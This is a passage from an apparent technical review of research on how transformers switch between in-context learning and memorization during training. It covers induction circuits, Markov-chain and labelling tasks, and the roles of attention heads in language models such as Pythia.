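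For example, suppose a half-formed induction circuit gives the correct state a probability of 0.12, while unigram retrieval gives it 0.2. If the gate drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the training signal for the induction circuit falls to a sixth of its previous strength, and the signal for retrieval grows by half. If the gate changes faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide the outcome even when the trailing circuit would eventually have been better. Gibson and colleagues offer the gate as an intuition for the race, not as a part they located in the network.

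The induction circuit and memorization start competing while the network is still doing unigram inference. The time the induction circuit takes to form does not depend on the number of chains, $K$, but memorization takes longer when there are more chains to store. At low $K$, unigram retrieval develops first, and the induction circuit never takes over. At high $K$, the induction circuit forms before retrieval works well.

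Gibson and colleagues located the boundary, at about 94 chains, by checking whether the induction score ever rose above 0.45 during training. This score is the second layer's attention to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Near the boundary, networks trained on the same chains could differ sharply depending on their random starting weights. Of 64 networks trained at $K = 94$, some formed the induction circuit early and others had still not formed it after 50,000 steps, with few in between. We would expect this split if a circuit that forms abruptly competes with another, because a small difference in the starting weights can determine which one forms first.

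Gibson and colleagues then changed how fast each competitor formed. To slow the induction circuit, they altered the gradient that trains the first layer to attend to the previous state, without changing what the network computes from any given weights. This should affect only the induction circuit at this stage, because unigram retrieval averages the whole sequence and does not use the previous state. The threshold roughly doubled. To speed up memorization, they gave the second feed-forward block the true identity of the chain, which the network normally has to infer, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

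If a storage limit set this threshold, slowing the induction circuit should not have moved it, since the network could store as many chains as before. Supplying the chain's identity is weaker evidence, because it makes the retrieval task easier as well as faster to learn. Both results come from only four random starts.

### Why the induction circuit forms suddenly

To explain the timing of the induction circuit, Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer with no feed-forward blocks. It trained on a new random chain for every sequence, so there was nothing to memorize. Symmetries in the task reduce the network to eight numbers plus each layer's preferences for particular positions. Like the full network, the reduced network plateaus at unigram inference for a long time before its loss drops sharply.

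Two quantities account for most of the change. $\delta$ measures how strongly the first layer favors the previous state, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the second layer favors positions where the state stored by the first layer matches the current state. Both start at zero, so both layers initially average over everything. Networks then reliably move towards positive values of both, where the induction circuit lies, but a simple calculation cannot explain why. Neither quantity is much use without the other, so the calculation suggests that the loss at first depends only on the product $\beta\delta$. This product is also positive when both quantities are negative, and its slope is zero at the start.

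A more careful calculation shows two weak statistical biases that push the network in the right direction. One acts on $\delta$, because random chains return to the state they were in two steps earlier slightly more often than chance. With ten states, the average probability is about 0.108 instead of 0.1. Attending a little more to the previous state therefore helps slightly, even without an induction head.

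The other bias acts on $\beta$. Suppose that state 7 often follows state 3, and that the current state is 3. Earlier occurrences of 7 tend to come right after a 3, so the first layer's average at those positions contains slightly too many 3s. A second layer that looks for 3s will then attend slightly more to positions holding a 7, which is a good guess for the next state. The effect shrinks with distance into the sequence, roughly as $1/i$ at position $i$, but it adds up over all positions. Near the plateau, for a sequence of length $N$,

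$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N \approx \log N .$$

Here $F_1 \approx 0.08$ measures the tendency to return, and $I$ is a positive constant that depends on the distribution of chains. Both pushes are divided by $N$, so they are weak in long sequences, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ grow slowly and steadily for a long time. Once $\beta$ and $\delta$ reach around 1, the softmax quickly sharpens attention and the loss drops suddenly.

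Because $\beta$ grows faster, it sets the formation time. This time is proportional to $N/\log N$ when training uses the loss only at the last position, and to about $2N/(\log N)^2$ when training uses the loss at every position, as in the full network. Lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 states should therefore multiply the formation time by about 3.2 with last-position loss and about 2.6 with loss at every position.

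To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a resampled one, which removes the tendency to return but keeps the longer-range statistics. As the theory predicts, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to training time, while $\delta$ grew with the square of training time because it now depended on $\beta$ to start growing. The $N/\log N$ law also held in a more ordinary two-layer transformer without the first feed-forward block. However, more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings have effects that the theory leaves out, so we can't use it to calculate when an induction head will form in a language model.

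### The second threshold

Above 94 chains, bigram retrieval can still replace bigram inference later in training. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes by counting the steps from the start of bigram inference until the training loss fell below that of perfect bigram inference, which is impossible without some memorization. The delay grew steeply with the number of chains $K$, roughly as $(K_2 - K)^{-2}$, where $K_2$ is the number at which the delay becomes infinite. The fitted value of $K_2$ was about 7,000.

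A separate estimate came from the share of training chains that the network memorized. Beyond about 256 chains, that share fell roughly along a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues regard the two estimates as consistent, but both are extrapolations. Training loss keeps falling slowly, so no finite run can show that a network will never memorize.

The decoder, the block that turns the task vector and the current state into probabilities, seems to limit how many chains the network can memorize. In the simplified version of the retrieval circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder barely changed it. The threshold also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, for vectors with fewer than 100 numbers. A set of 7,000 chains over ten states has 630,000 free probabilities.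 The network may still be able to tell many of the chains apart when it can no longer produce the right probabilities for each.

| Number of training chains | What the network does | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Goes from unigram inference to retrieval | Memorization is faster than the induction circuit |
| From about 94 to 5,000–7,000 | Forms the induction circuit, then replaces it with bigram retrieval | The induction circuit is faster, but retrieval reaches a lower loss |
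| Above 5,000–7,000 | Forms the induction circuit and should keep it | The decoder cannot store enough chains to do better |

Researchers had proposed two explanations for why diverse training data favour generalization: the network learns to generalize before it can memorize, or it lacks the capacity to memorize. In the Markov-chain task, each explains a different threshold. Experiments near 94 chains will support the first explanation, and experiments near 7,000 will support the second. Between the two thresholds, the length of training determines whether the network generalizes or memorizes.

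### Circuits that interact only through the loss

The case for learning speed was first made in a labelling task. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) trained a one-layer transformer on random vectors, each with one of two labels. Each sequence contained 100 labelled items followed by a query that matched one of them. Each item shared a token with its label, so the network needed no previous-token head and could perform ICL with one attention layer. The network learned only IWL when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 item-label pairs, and only ICL when it had far more. Reddy also co-wrote the Markov-chain study, so the two studies do not come from separate groups.

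Nguyen and Reddy explain this with a model in which the two strategies use separate parts. The feed-forward block receives only the query and recalls its label, the attention head finds the matching item in the context and copies its label, and the network adds the two scores. The circuits still affect each other, because once one gets an answer right, little error is left to train the other. Early in training, the ICL circuit's signal is proportional to $c/N$, where $N$ is the number of items in the context and $c$ is the average probability that the feed-forward block gives to the wrong label. Before any memorization, $c$ is about one half. It falls towards zero as the block learns the labels, and if it gets there before the ICL circuit forms, that circuit never forms.

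This model gives a test for whether speed or capacity sets the threshold. The total signal available to ICL over the whole of training is

$$I = 2\int_0^\infty c(t)\,dt ,$$

and ICL forms if $I$ exceeds the time that ICL would need without any competition. If the block can never learn all the labels, $c$ stays above zero, $I$ is infinite and ICL always forms eventually. That is a capacity limit. If the block can learn them all, $I$ is finite and the outcome depends on speed. Nguyen and Reddy measured $c$ in feed-forward networks trained separately on 500 to 50,000 pairs. $I$ was always finite and grew as the number of pairs to the power 0.7, so the threshold near 10,000 came from speed.

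The theory also predicts how the threshold depends on the context length $N$. The time ICL takes to form is proportional to $N$, so the number of pairs at the threshold should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. In the trained transformers, the exponent was about 1.41. This agreement is good evidence for the model because the 0.7 came from networks without attention.

As in the Markov-chain task, a weak bias in the data helps the circuit start to form. When labels are random, the more common label in a context is slightly more likely to be the query's label. Using this clue moves the attention head toward ICL. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 items with each label, far more networks failed to learn ICL.

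*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a related result for a two-layer attention-only network, in which the IWL circuit forms first. Once the network has stored the associations, the training signal for the induction circuit shrinks to about $f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$ of its former size, where $f_r$ is the fraction of the data that uses rare tokens with no stored partner, and $f_v$ is the fraction of the time that common tokens appear with an unusual partner. If both fractions are 0.1, 19% of the signal remains. Repeating the relevant pair within a context strengthens the signal, and two copies roughly double it when most of the context is unrelated. The proof relies on simplifications, including fixed value matrices.

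In the cases above, the strategies compete without sharing any parts, whereas Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that ICL and CIWL share almost the whole second layer. Network design may explain much of the difference. The one-layer network has a feed-forward block that can store labels by itself, leaving the attention head free for ICL. The two-layer labelling network has no such block, so both strategies have to use attention.

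But separate circuits don't explain everything in the two-layer network. In the model of Nguyen and Reddy, having nothing to memorize can only help ICL, because $c$ stays at one half. Yet the labelling network stalled on ICL-only data and learned ICL quickly when the labels were fixed. The model also implies that ICL, once formed, greatly slows memorization, so preventing ICL should speed up the in-weights strategy. But in the blocking experiment, CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule with or without ICL. Help through shared parts might have cancelled the slowdown, or ICL might have left enough error for CIWL to keep learning. The experiment doesn't show which.

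The two accounts also differ on why ICL fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, ICL fades only if training penalizes large weights more in the attention head than in the feed-forward block. As the feed-forward block learns the labels, the benefit of ICL falls until it no longer outweighs the penalty. In the four-vector model, ICL fades because of competition for the first layer, even without a penalty on weights.

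### Generalization as unfinished memorization

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, by Turnbull and Simon, goes further and explains transience without any circuits. The task is in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, plus some noise, and then a final input whose output the model must predict. The rules come from a fixed training set. The memorizing solution averages the training rules, weighting each by how well it fits the context, much as bigram retrieval does with chains. The generalizing solution is ridge regression, which estimates the rule from the examples and shrinks the estimate slightly towards zero.

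An invented example with a single input shows how one solution can be an unfinished version of the other. Suppose training uses only two rules, a slope of +1 and a slope of −1. Let $r$ be the slope that best fits the examples in the context, with a standard error of 0.5. The best estimate of the true slope on the training data is $\tanh(4r)$, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply from near −1 to near +1. The best straight-line estimate is $0.8r$, which is also the ridge regression estimate for normally distributed slopes with mean 0 and variance 1.

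| Best-fitting slope in the context | Straight-line estimate | S-shaped estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training rule) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (a new rule) | 0.40 | 0.96 |

A model that learns the straight line first will do reasonably well on a new slope of 0.5. As it learns the bends in the curve, it does better on the training slopes and worse on the new one. Its training loss falls throughout, and no second mechanism replaces the first.

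Turnbull and Simon show that this happens in kernel regression, a method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Kernel regression can't develop new features or form circuits, but it learns the simpler polynomial parts of the memorizing solution first. In the regression task, it learns the average training rule, then a term that estimates the rule from the context, and finally higher-degree terms that pull the estimate towards the nearest training rule. The generalizing solution is approximately the memorizing solution without these last terms, so Turnbull and Simon call transience "an underfitting phenomenon". Gibson and colleagues focus on a later part of the same process, describing the loss of bigram inference as a form of overfitting.

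The higher-degree terms depend on how far the training rules depart from a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 12-layer transformers trained on 256 rules, changing the rules' kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) while keeping their number, mean and covariance fixed. Networks trained on rules with ordinary kurtosis generalized at first and then memorized. Reducing the relevant kurtosis term to 0.3 of its usual size delayed memorization, and removing it kept the networks generalizing throughout training. The lowest error that memorization could reach differed only slightly between the sets, too little to explain the difference in behavior. The experiment directly manipulates the theory's proposed cause, and it suggests that the number of training tasks matters partly because larger random sets more closely resemble the distribution they came from.

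Turnbull and Simon show that transience does not require two competing circuits, since it also occurs in kernel methods. Transformers could still have separate circuits. In the transformer experiment, they measured only the error on training rules and new rules. A network could produce the same error by computing the simple part of the function with some heads and the higher-degree corrections with others. Their statement that we can understand the process "without reference to feature learning or circuit formation" therefore applies only to explaining the network's outputs.

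In the Markov-chain task, attention readouts show that the second layer changes its role. The closest match to the underfitting account in this task is Gibson and colleagues' network with a second layer that can only average, because the same design can either generalize or memorize.

The account is also harder to apply to the labelling task. In the regression task, noise makes every context possible under the training rules, so the memorizing solution gives a definite answer even for a context from a new rule. The labelling network's training data never includes sequences like those of the Flip evaluator, so ICL and CIWL can both fit that data well and still disagree on Flip sequences. ICL therefore need not be an unfinished form of CIWL. Turnbull and Simon analyze only in-context linear regression and leave other tasks to future work.

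*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also works from outputs alone. It sets the weights in its average of two predictors by treating training as Bayesian updating. The log odds for memorizing equal a loss term, which grows with training because memorizing fits the data better, minus a complexity term, which grows with the number of tasks to store. The simpler predictor therefore dominates early, and the better-fitting one takes over later. The account predicts that the time until the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Experiments on Balls and Urns broadly agreed, although the last two observed switches departed from the prediction. The account can predict when a network changes strategy, but not which heads change or whether the strategies share any.

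### The cheaper strategy and the scaffold idea

Ku and colleagues, who explain the order of the strategies by how hard each is to learn, measured the cost of a strategy as the total loss that a network accumulates while learning it:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x_t;\, \theta_{t-1}) ,$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ are the weights after training on all the earlier examples. A strategy that the network learns quickly has a low total. To measure ICL by itself, they used training data with rules that changed constantly and contexts that were always right. To measure IWL, they kept the rules fixed and made the contexts unreliable. For the sine curves, the sum used squared error in place of the log-probability.

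Over 50,000 steps, ICL was easier to learn on the handwritten characters and IWL was easier on the sine curves, and networks adopted the easier strategy first in each case. For the characters, ICL needs only one matching operation, while IWL needs 1,623 stored labels. For the sine curves, a network can quickly store one typical wave in its weights, but ICL requires it to fit a curve to ten points in a single pass. Cutting the number of characters to 100 reversed the order, which supports this explanation because IWL then had fewer labels to store.

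Measuring how hard each strategy is to learn on its own can mislead when one strategy helps the other. In the two-layer labelling network, CIWL would seem easier to learn by this measure, because ICL-only training stalls, yet ICL dominated first on bursty data. The relevant measure there is how hard ICL is to learn while the fixed labels are also training the second layer.

Ku and colleagues also ask whether early ICL might act as a scaffold that speeds up IWL, but they did not test this. The idea comes from the Baldwin effect in evolutionary biology, in which organisms that can adapt within their lifetimes survive in a new environment long enough for genetic change to make the useful trait innate.

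In the labelling network, the blocking experiment is evidence against the scaffold idea. The clearest help that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found was in the opposite direction, with a second layer trained for CIWL helping the network learn ICL. But even a one-layer network can learn CIWL, so a scaffold could do little to speed it up. The scaffold idea concerns complex tasks, where the in-weights solution is hard to learn.

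Bigram retrieval would be a better test because it is a more complex circuit and, like the induction circuit, needs a first layer that attends to the previous state. If there is a scaffold effect, bigram retrieval should appear later in the averaging-only networks of Gibson and colleagues, which cannot form an induction head, than in ordinary networks of the same size. The vectors would need well under 100 dimensions, because wider networks can generalize without an induction head and might have a scaffold anyway.

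## Changes of role among attention heads in language models

In the labelling network, the second-layer heads first served ICL and then CIWL, the hybrid strategy that remains at the end of training. This result combines three claims that each need their own evidence in language models: a head can change role during training, two strategies can use the same heads, and one strategy can replace another, which changes the model's answer when the two disagree. In language models, several groups have found heads that change role. The evidence for shared heads is weaker, and nobody appears to have shown one strategy replacing another as CIWL replaces ICL.

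### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Users often give a language model a few-shot prompt, which consists of a few worked examples followed by a new case. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a good model continues with "Cairo". An induction head cannot supply this answer because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt. The model uses the examples to identify the task and retrieves the fact from its weights, much as bigram retrieval uses the context to select a stored transition matrix.

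Some heads carry a summary of the task, called a function vector, which resembles the task vector in the Markov-chain networks. Adding it to the model's internal state makes the model perform the task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector (FV) heads with induction heads in 12 models. Seven were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all with public training checkpoints. The others were four sizes of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

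They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they measured attention on repeated random tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. For the FV score, they shuffled the answers in few-shot prompts, so that Greece might go with Beijing. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task and measured the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

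$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, average output inserted}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}) .$$

If the insertion raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.1 to 0.3, the head scores 0.2 on that prompt. The final score is the average over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. Unlike the induction score, which measures where a head attends on random text, the FV score measures how the head's output affects the model's predictions on meaningful prompts.

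Yin and Steinhardt classified the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by FV score as FV heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores are still related, since in most models FV heads rank at about the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads rank equally high on FV score.

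This correlation affects the results of ablation. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top 1% to 20% of heads with their averages, which in the largest Pythia model means roughly 10 to 205 of 1,024 heads. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than removing random heads. They then spared the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still lowered it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so results from very small models can be misleading.

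The result reverses for Olsson and colleagues' broader measure of ICL, the drop in prediction error over the course of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that measure more than removing FV heads did. Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal in three models with about 3 billion parameters. Which heads "drive ICL" therefore depends on how ICL is defined.

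### Heads that begin as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt measured the induction and function vector (FV) scores of attention heads in the seven Pythia models at eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. FV scores began to rise at around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training.

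Many heads that ended as strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. In contrast, heads that ended as induction heads had low FV scores at every checkpoint. Timing explains part of this asymmetry, since induction forms long before the FV mechanism, but a head could still have changed from FV to induction during the remaining 127,000 steps.

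Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectural explanations. In one, induction is a stepping stone to the FV mechanism. Heads learn induction first because it is simpler, and some later develop the FV mechanism, which works better for few-shot tasks. This fits the order of events and the position of FV heads in slightly deeper layers, but it does not explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

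The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention spreads over more functions, even though it can still do induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing FV heads with low induction scores still substantially lowers few-shot accuracy. But that ablation uses scores from the end of training, so it is little evidence of what those heads could do earlier.

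Yin and Steinhardt's scores also can't distinguish a head that has learned a new function from one that now receives different input from earlier layers, as happened in the second layer of the labelling network. Transplanting weights between checkpoints could separate the two cases.

The closest parallel among the small networks is the switch from bigram inference to bigram retrieval in the Markov-chain task. But that network had only one head in its second layer, so induction ended when the head changed role. A language model has hundreds of heads, and many remain induction heads.

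### Where former induction heads go

Individual heads can also leave the induction circuit without becoming FV heads. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed every head through up to ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three models with about a billion active parameters each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks.

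Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to a baseline position. Of all the heads in either the first set to pass this test or the final set, only about a third were in both (0.33, 0.33 and 0.29 in the three models). In OLMo, the sets differed because some heads joined late. In the other two models, strong early heads also dropped out. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads' attention to the correct position fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

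Xu then removed the heads that had lost the induction pattern and measured how accuracy changed on a test where a pair of random tokens appears once and its first token appears again at the end.

| Heads that lost the induction pattern | Where they attend at the end of training | Effect of removing them when the circuit formed | Effect of removing them at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three heads | The first token of the sequence | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
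| OLMoE, all such heads | Mixed | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| OLMoE, one of these heads | The previous occurrence of the current token | not measured | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE, another of these heads | The first token of the sequence | not measured | −0.3 points |

Induction heads that turn into attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the input, no longer contribute to induction. Those that come to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token still do, and Xu argues that they have moved to another step of the same circuit. When Xu removed an OLMoE head that had attended this way throughout training and had never been an induction head, accuracy also fell by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads from the same layer.

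Ablation gives better evidence for a change of role than scores alone, because it shows that the Pythia heads mattered for induction at one time and not at another. But there is only one training run per model, only OLMoE shows the change to detecting repeats, and final accuracy on the test is only about 4% to 5%, so a difference of a few points depends on few sequences.

Xu did not measure FV scores, so it is unclear how these results fit with those of Yin and Steinhardt. A head that attends to the first token of random text may still do something useful on a few-shot prompt, where there is a task to detect, so some of Xu's retired Pythia heads could be FV heads. Scoring them on few-shot prompts would show whether they are.

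Kapl and colleagues found much more continuity in a model that grew from four layers to 36 by copying layers during training. Ten of its 12 strongest final induction heads descended from two heads that already had high induction scores before the first copying. Early induction heads therefore do not always change role, even though each copy trained independently afterwards and could have done so.

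### Training a model with less induction

If induction is a necessary stepping stone, a model that barely learns it should struggle to develop FV heads. Testing this requires changing the training, because checkpoints only show what happened in an ordinary run. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings but ignored the loss at every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same context. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. They call the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

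The Hapax model ended up 66% less accurate on repeated random sequences than a model trained normally. The loss of training signal does not explain this gap, because a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5% on this test at step 5,000, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce rather than copy, such as naming a capital city. In some of these tasks, the correct answer happens to appear among the examples, so they also ran a version that excluded those examples.

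| Model | Accuracy with ordinary examples | Accuracy when no example contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| Hapax | 19.5% | 22.1% |

With the answer excluded, both models began to improve at similar points in training. The Hapax model had fewer and weaker induction heads, yet FV heads still formed, and ablation showed that they mattered for these tasks. FV heads can therefore form without a strong induction circuit. Similarly, blocking ICL in the labelling network left the development of CIWL almost unchanged.

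The experiment does not rule out a weaker form of the stepping-stone idea. Some copying remained after the 66% reduction, and a few weak induction heads might be enough to start the process. A stricter variant, which also ignored near-repeats, cut copying by 89%. When no example contained the answer, this variant and the normal model differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the variant did better on 16 of them. The runs ended at step 19,900, soon after FV scores start to rise in Pythia, so they show that FV heads can emerge without much induction but not whether those heads would become as strong as in a full-length run. The main results come from one random seed per condition, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

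### Recognizing the labels and choosing between them

To answer a few-shot classification prompt, a model has to work out which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and then which one fits the new case. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for attention heads that do each job in six fully trained models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

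Each label has a direction in the model's final vector that raises that label's score. Let $w_y$ be the direction for label $y$, $a$ a head's output at the last position, and $Pa$ the part of that output that lies in the space spanned by the label directions. The two scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{mapping} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a\cdot(w_{\text{correct}} - w_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert} .$$

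In a made-up example, the directions for "positive" and "negative" are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and "positive" is correct. A head with output $(2,2,1)$ has a recognition score of 2.83 but a mapping score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head with output $(0.5,-0.5,2)$ has a recognition score of only 0.71, but its mapping score is 1.41, the highest possible here, because it raises "positive" and lowers "negative" by the same amount.

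Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with mapping heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for recognition but only at about the top 50% for mapping, which is where randomly chosen heads would rank.

In a sentiment prompt, the last token is often the colon after "Sentiment", and the same colon precedes every earlier label. An induction head therefore attends to all of those labels and copies a mixture of them, which identifies the options but doesn't select one. In the labelling network, by contrast, the induction head selected the correct label by matching the query drawing to one item.

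Recognition heads resemble CIWL because they use the context to narrow the answer to a set of labels and ignore which example goes with which label. If a model then uses what it already knows about the new case to choose from that set, the whole process is close to CIWL.

A CIWL head restricts the options and picks one of them, whereas a recognition head only promotes the options. CIWL also requires the answer to appear in the input, while Yang and colleagues designed the recognition score to capture related words that the examples never use, such as "favourable" when the labels are "positive" and "negative". They examined fully trained models, so their results do not show whether recognition heads had a different role earlier in training.

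### Two routes for copying

Copying can involve more than one kind of head. Language models split many words into pieces, so that "waxwing" may become "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that some heads copy the next piece, as ordinary induction heads do, while others, called concept induction heads, carry the meaning of the whole word. To find the concept induction heads, they transplanted a head's output into a prompt with no earlier copy of the word and checked whether it made the word's second piece more likely. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

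Removing token induction heads from Llama 2 stopped it from copying nonsense but left translation intact. When concept induction heads were removed instead, the model could still copy nonsense but got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. It could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because both kinds of head can copy them. With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased passages that it would otherwise have copied word for word.

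Concept heads also differ from FV heads. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of concept heads from one translation prompt to another, the model translated the first prompt's word into the second prompt's target language. When they moved the outputs of FV heads, the model translated the second prompt's word into the first prompt's target language. But in both Llama models they studied, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest FV score, so a single head can contribute to both functions.

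This and the 5% to 15% overlap in some of Yin and Steinhardt's models are the main evidence that two in-context mechanisms share heads. The evidence comes from scores in finished models. No one has shown that a shared head does the same job for both mechanisms, whereas the transplants did show this for the second layer of the labelling network.

Feucht and colleagues also scored heads during training and found that some of the top concept heads in OLMo 2 were good at copying single tokens before they specialized in concepts. The pattern was less clear in Pythia. As with FV heads, the same head sometimes does a simpler kind of copying before a more abstract one, and the simpler route remains in the finished model.

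### Whether one strategy replaces another

If a language model underwent a replacement like the one in the labelling network, it would at first follow its context when the context and its stored knowledge disagree, and later stop doing so. None of the studies of attention heads tests for both behaviours.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) provide the closest behavioural evidence in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They tested several open models at 16 intermediate checkpoints and the final one, on 16 classification datasets. In one condition, the examples had random labels from the right set, so the model had to choose using its own knowledge, much as in the CIWL evaluator. In another, meaningless symbols replaced the labels, so the model had to learn the mapping from the examples, as in the ICL evaluator. They counted a case of competition whenever accuracy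 in one condition rose and accuracy in the other fell by more than one percentage point between successive checkpoints.

In every model, the two accuracies sometimes moved in opposite directions, and in some models they did so more than half the time. But two accuracies that fluctuated independently would also do this about half the time, so the count by itself is weak evidence of competition. Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final few-shot accuracy (a correlation of −0.59), and in the Pythia family, competition was mostly less intense in larger models. Wang and colleagues describe repeated fluctuation rather than one strategy replacing another. They did not examine attention heads, and their tests have no equivalent of the Flip evaluator.

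Other measurements are evidence against replacement. In the Pythia models Yin and Steinhardt studied, few-shot accuracy rose from when induction heads appeared until the end of training, whereas ICL in the labelling network peaked and then fell.

One of Xu's results hints that the model became less reliable at copying a random pair after a single occurrence, although Xu describes the induction ability as stable. Removing a few heads when the induction circuit formed lowered accuracy on this test by about 10 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10% at the time, compared with 4% to 5% at the end of training. Even if the decline is real, it does not show that an in-weights strategy took over, since the weights cannot store random pairs.

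In-weights strategies may not fully replace ICL on ordinary text. In the labelling task, the weights could in principle answer every training sequence, but much of what repeats within a document, such as an invented name, is impossible to know in advance. At step 5,000, Şahin and colleagues measured a validation loss of 2.67 for the normal model and 3.76 for the Hapax model, which suggests how much copying helps. An in-weights strategy could still displace ICL on narrower material, such as well-known facts that the text also states.

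Testing that would require applying a version of the Flip evaluator for facts to many checkpoints, then transplanting early or late layers between them. Pythia's developers have released 154 checkpoints for each model size, which could be used for this. So far, the largest network used to test the account from the labelling task is the 12-layer one that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained with identical drawings, and it was not trained on text.
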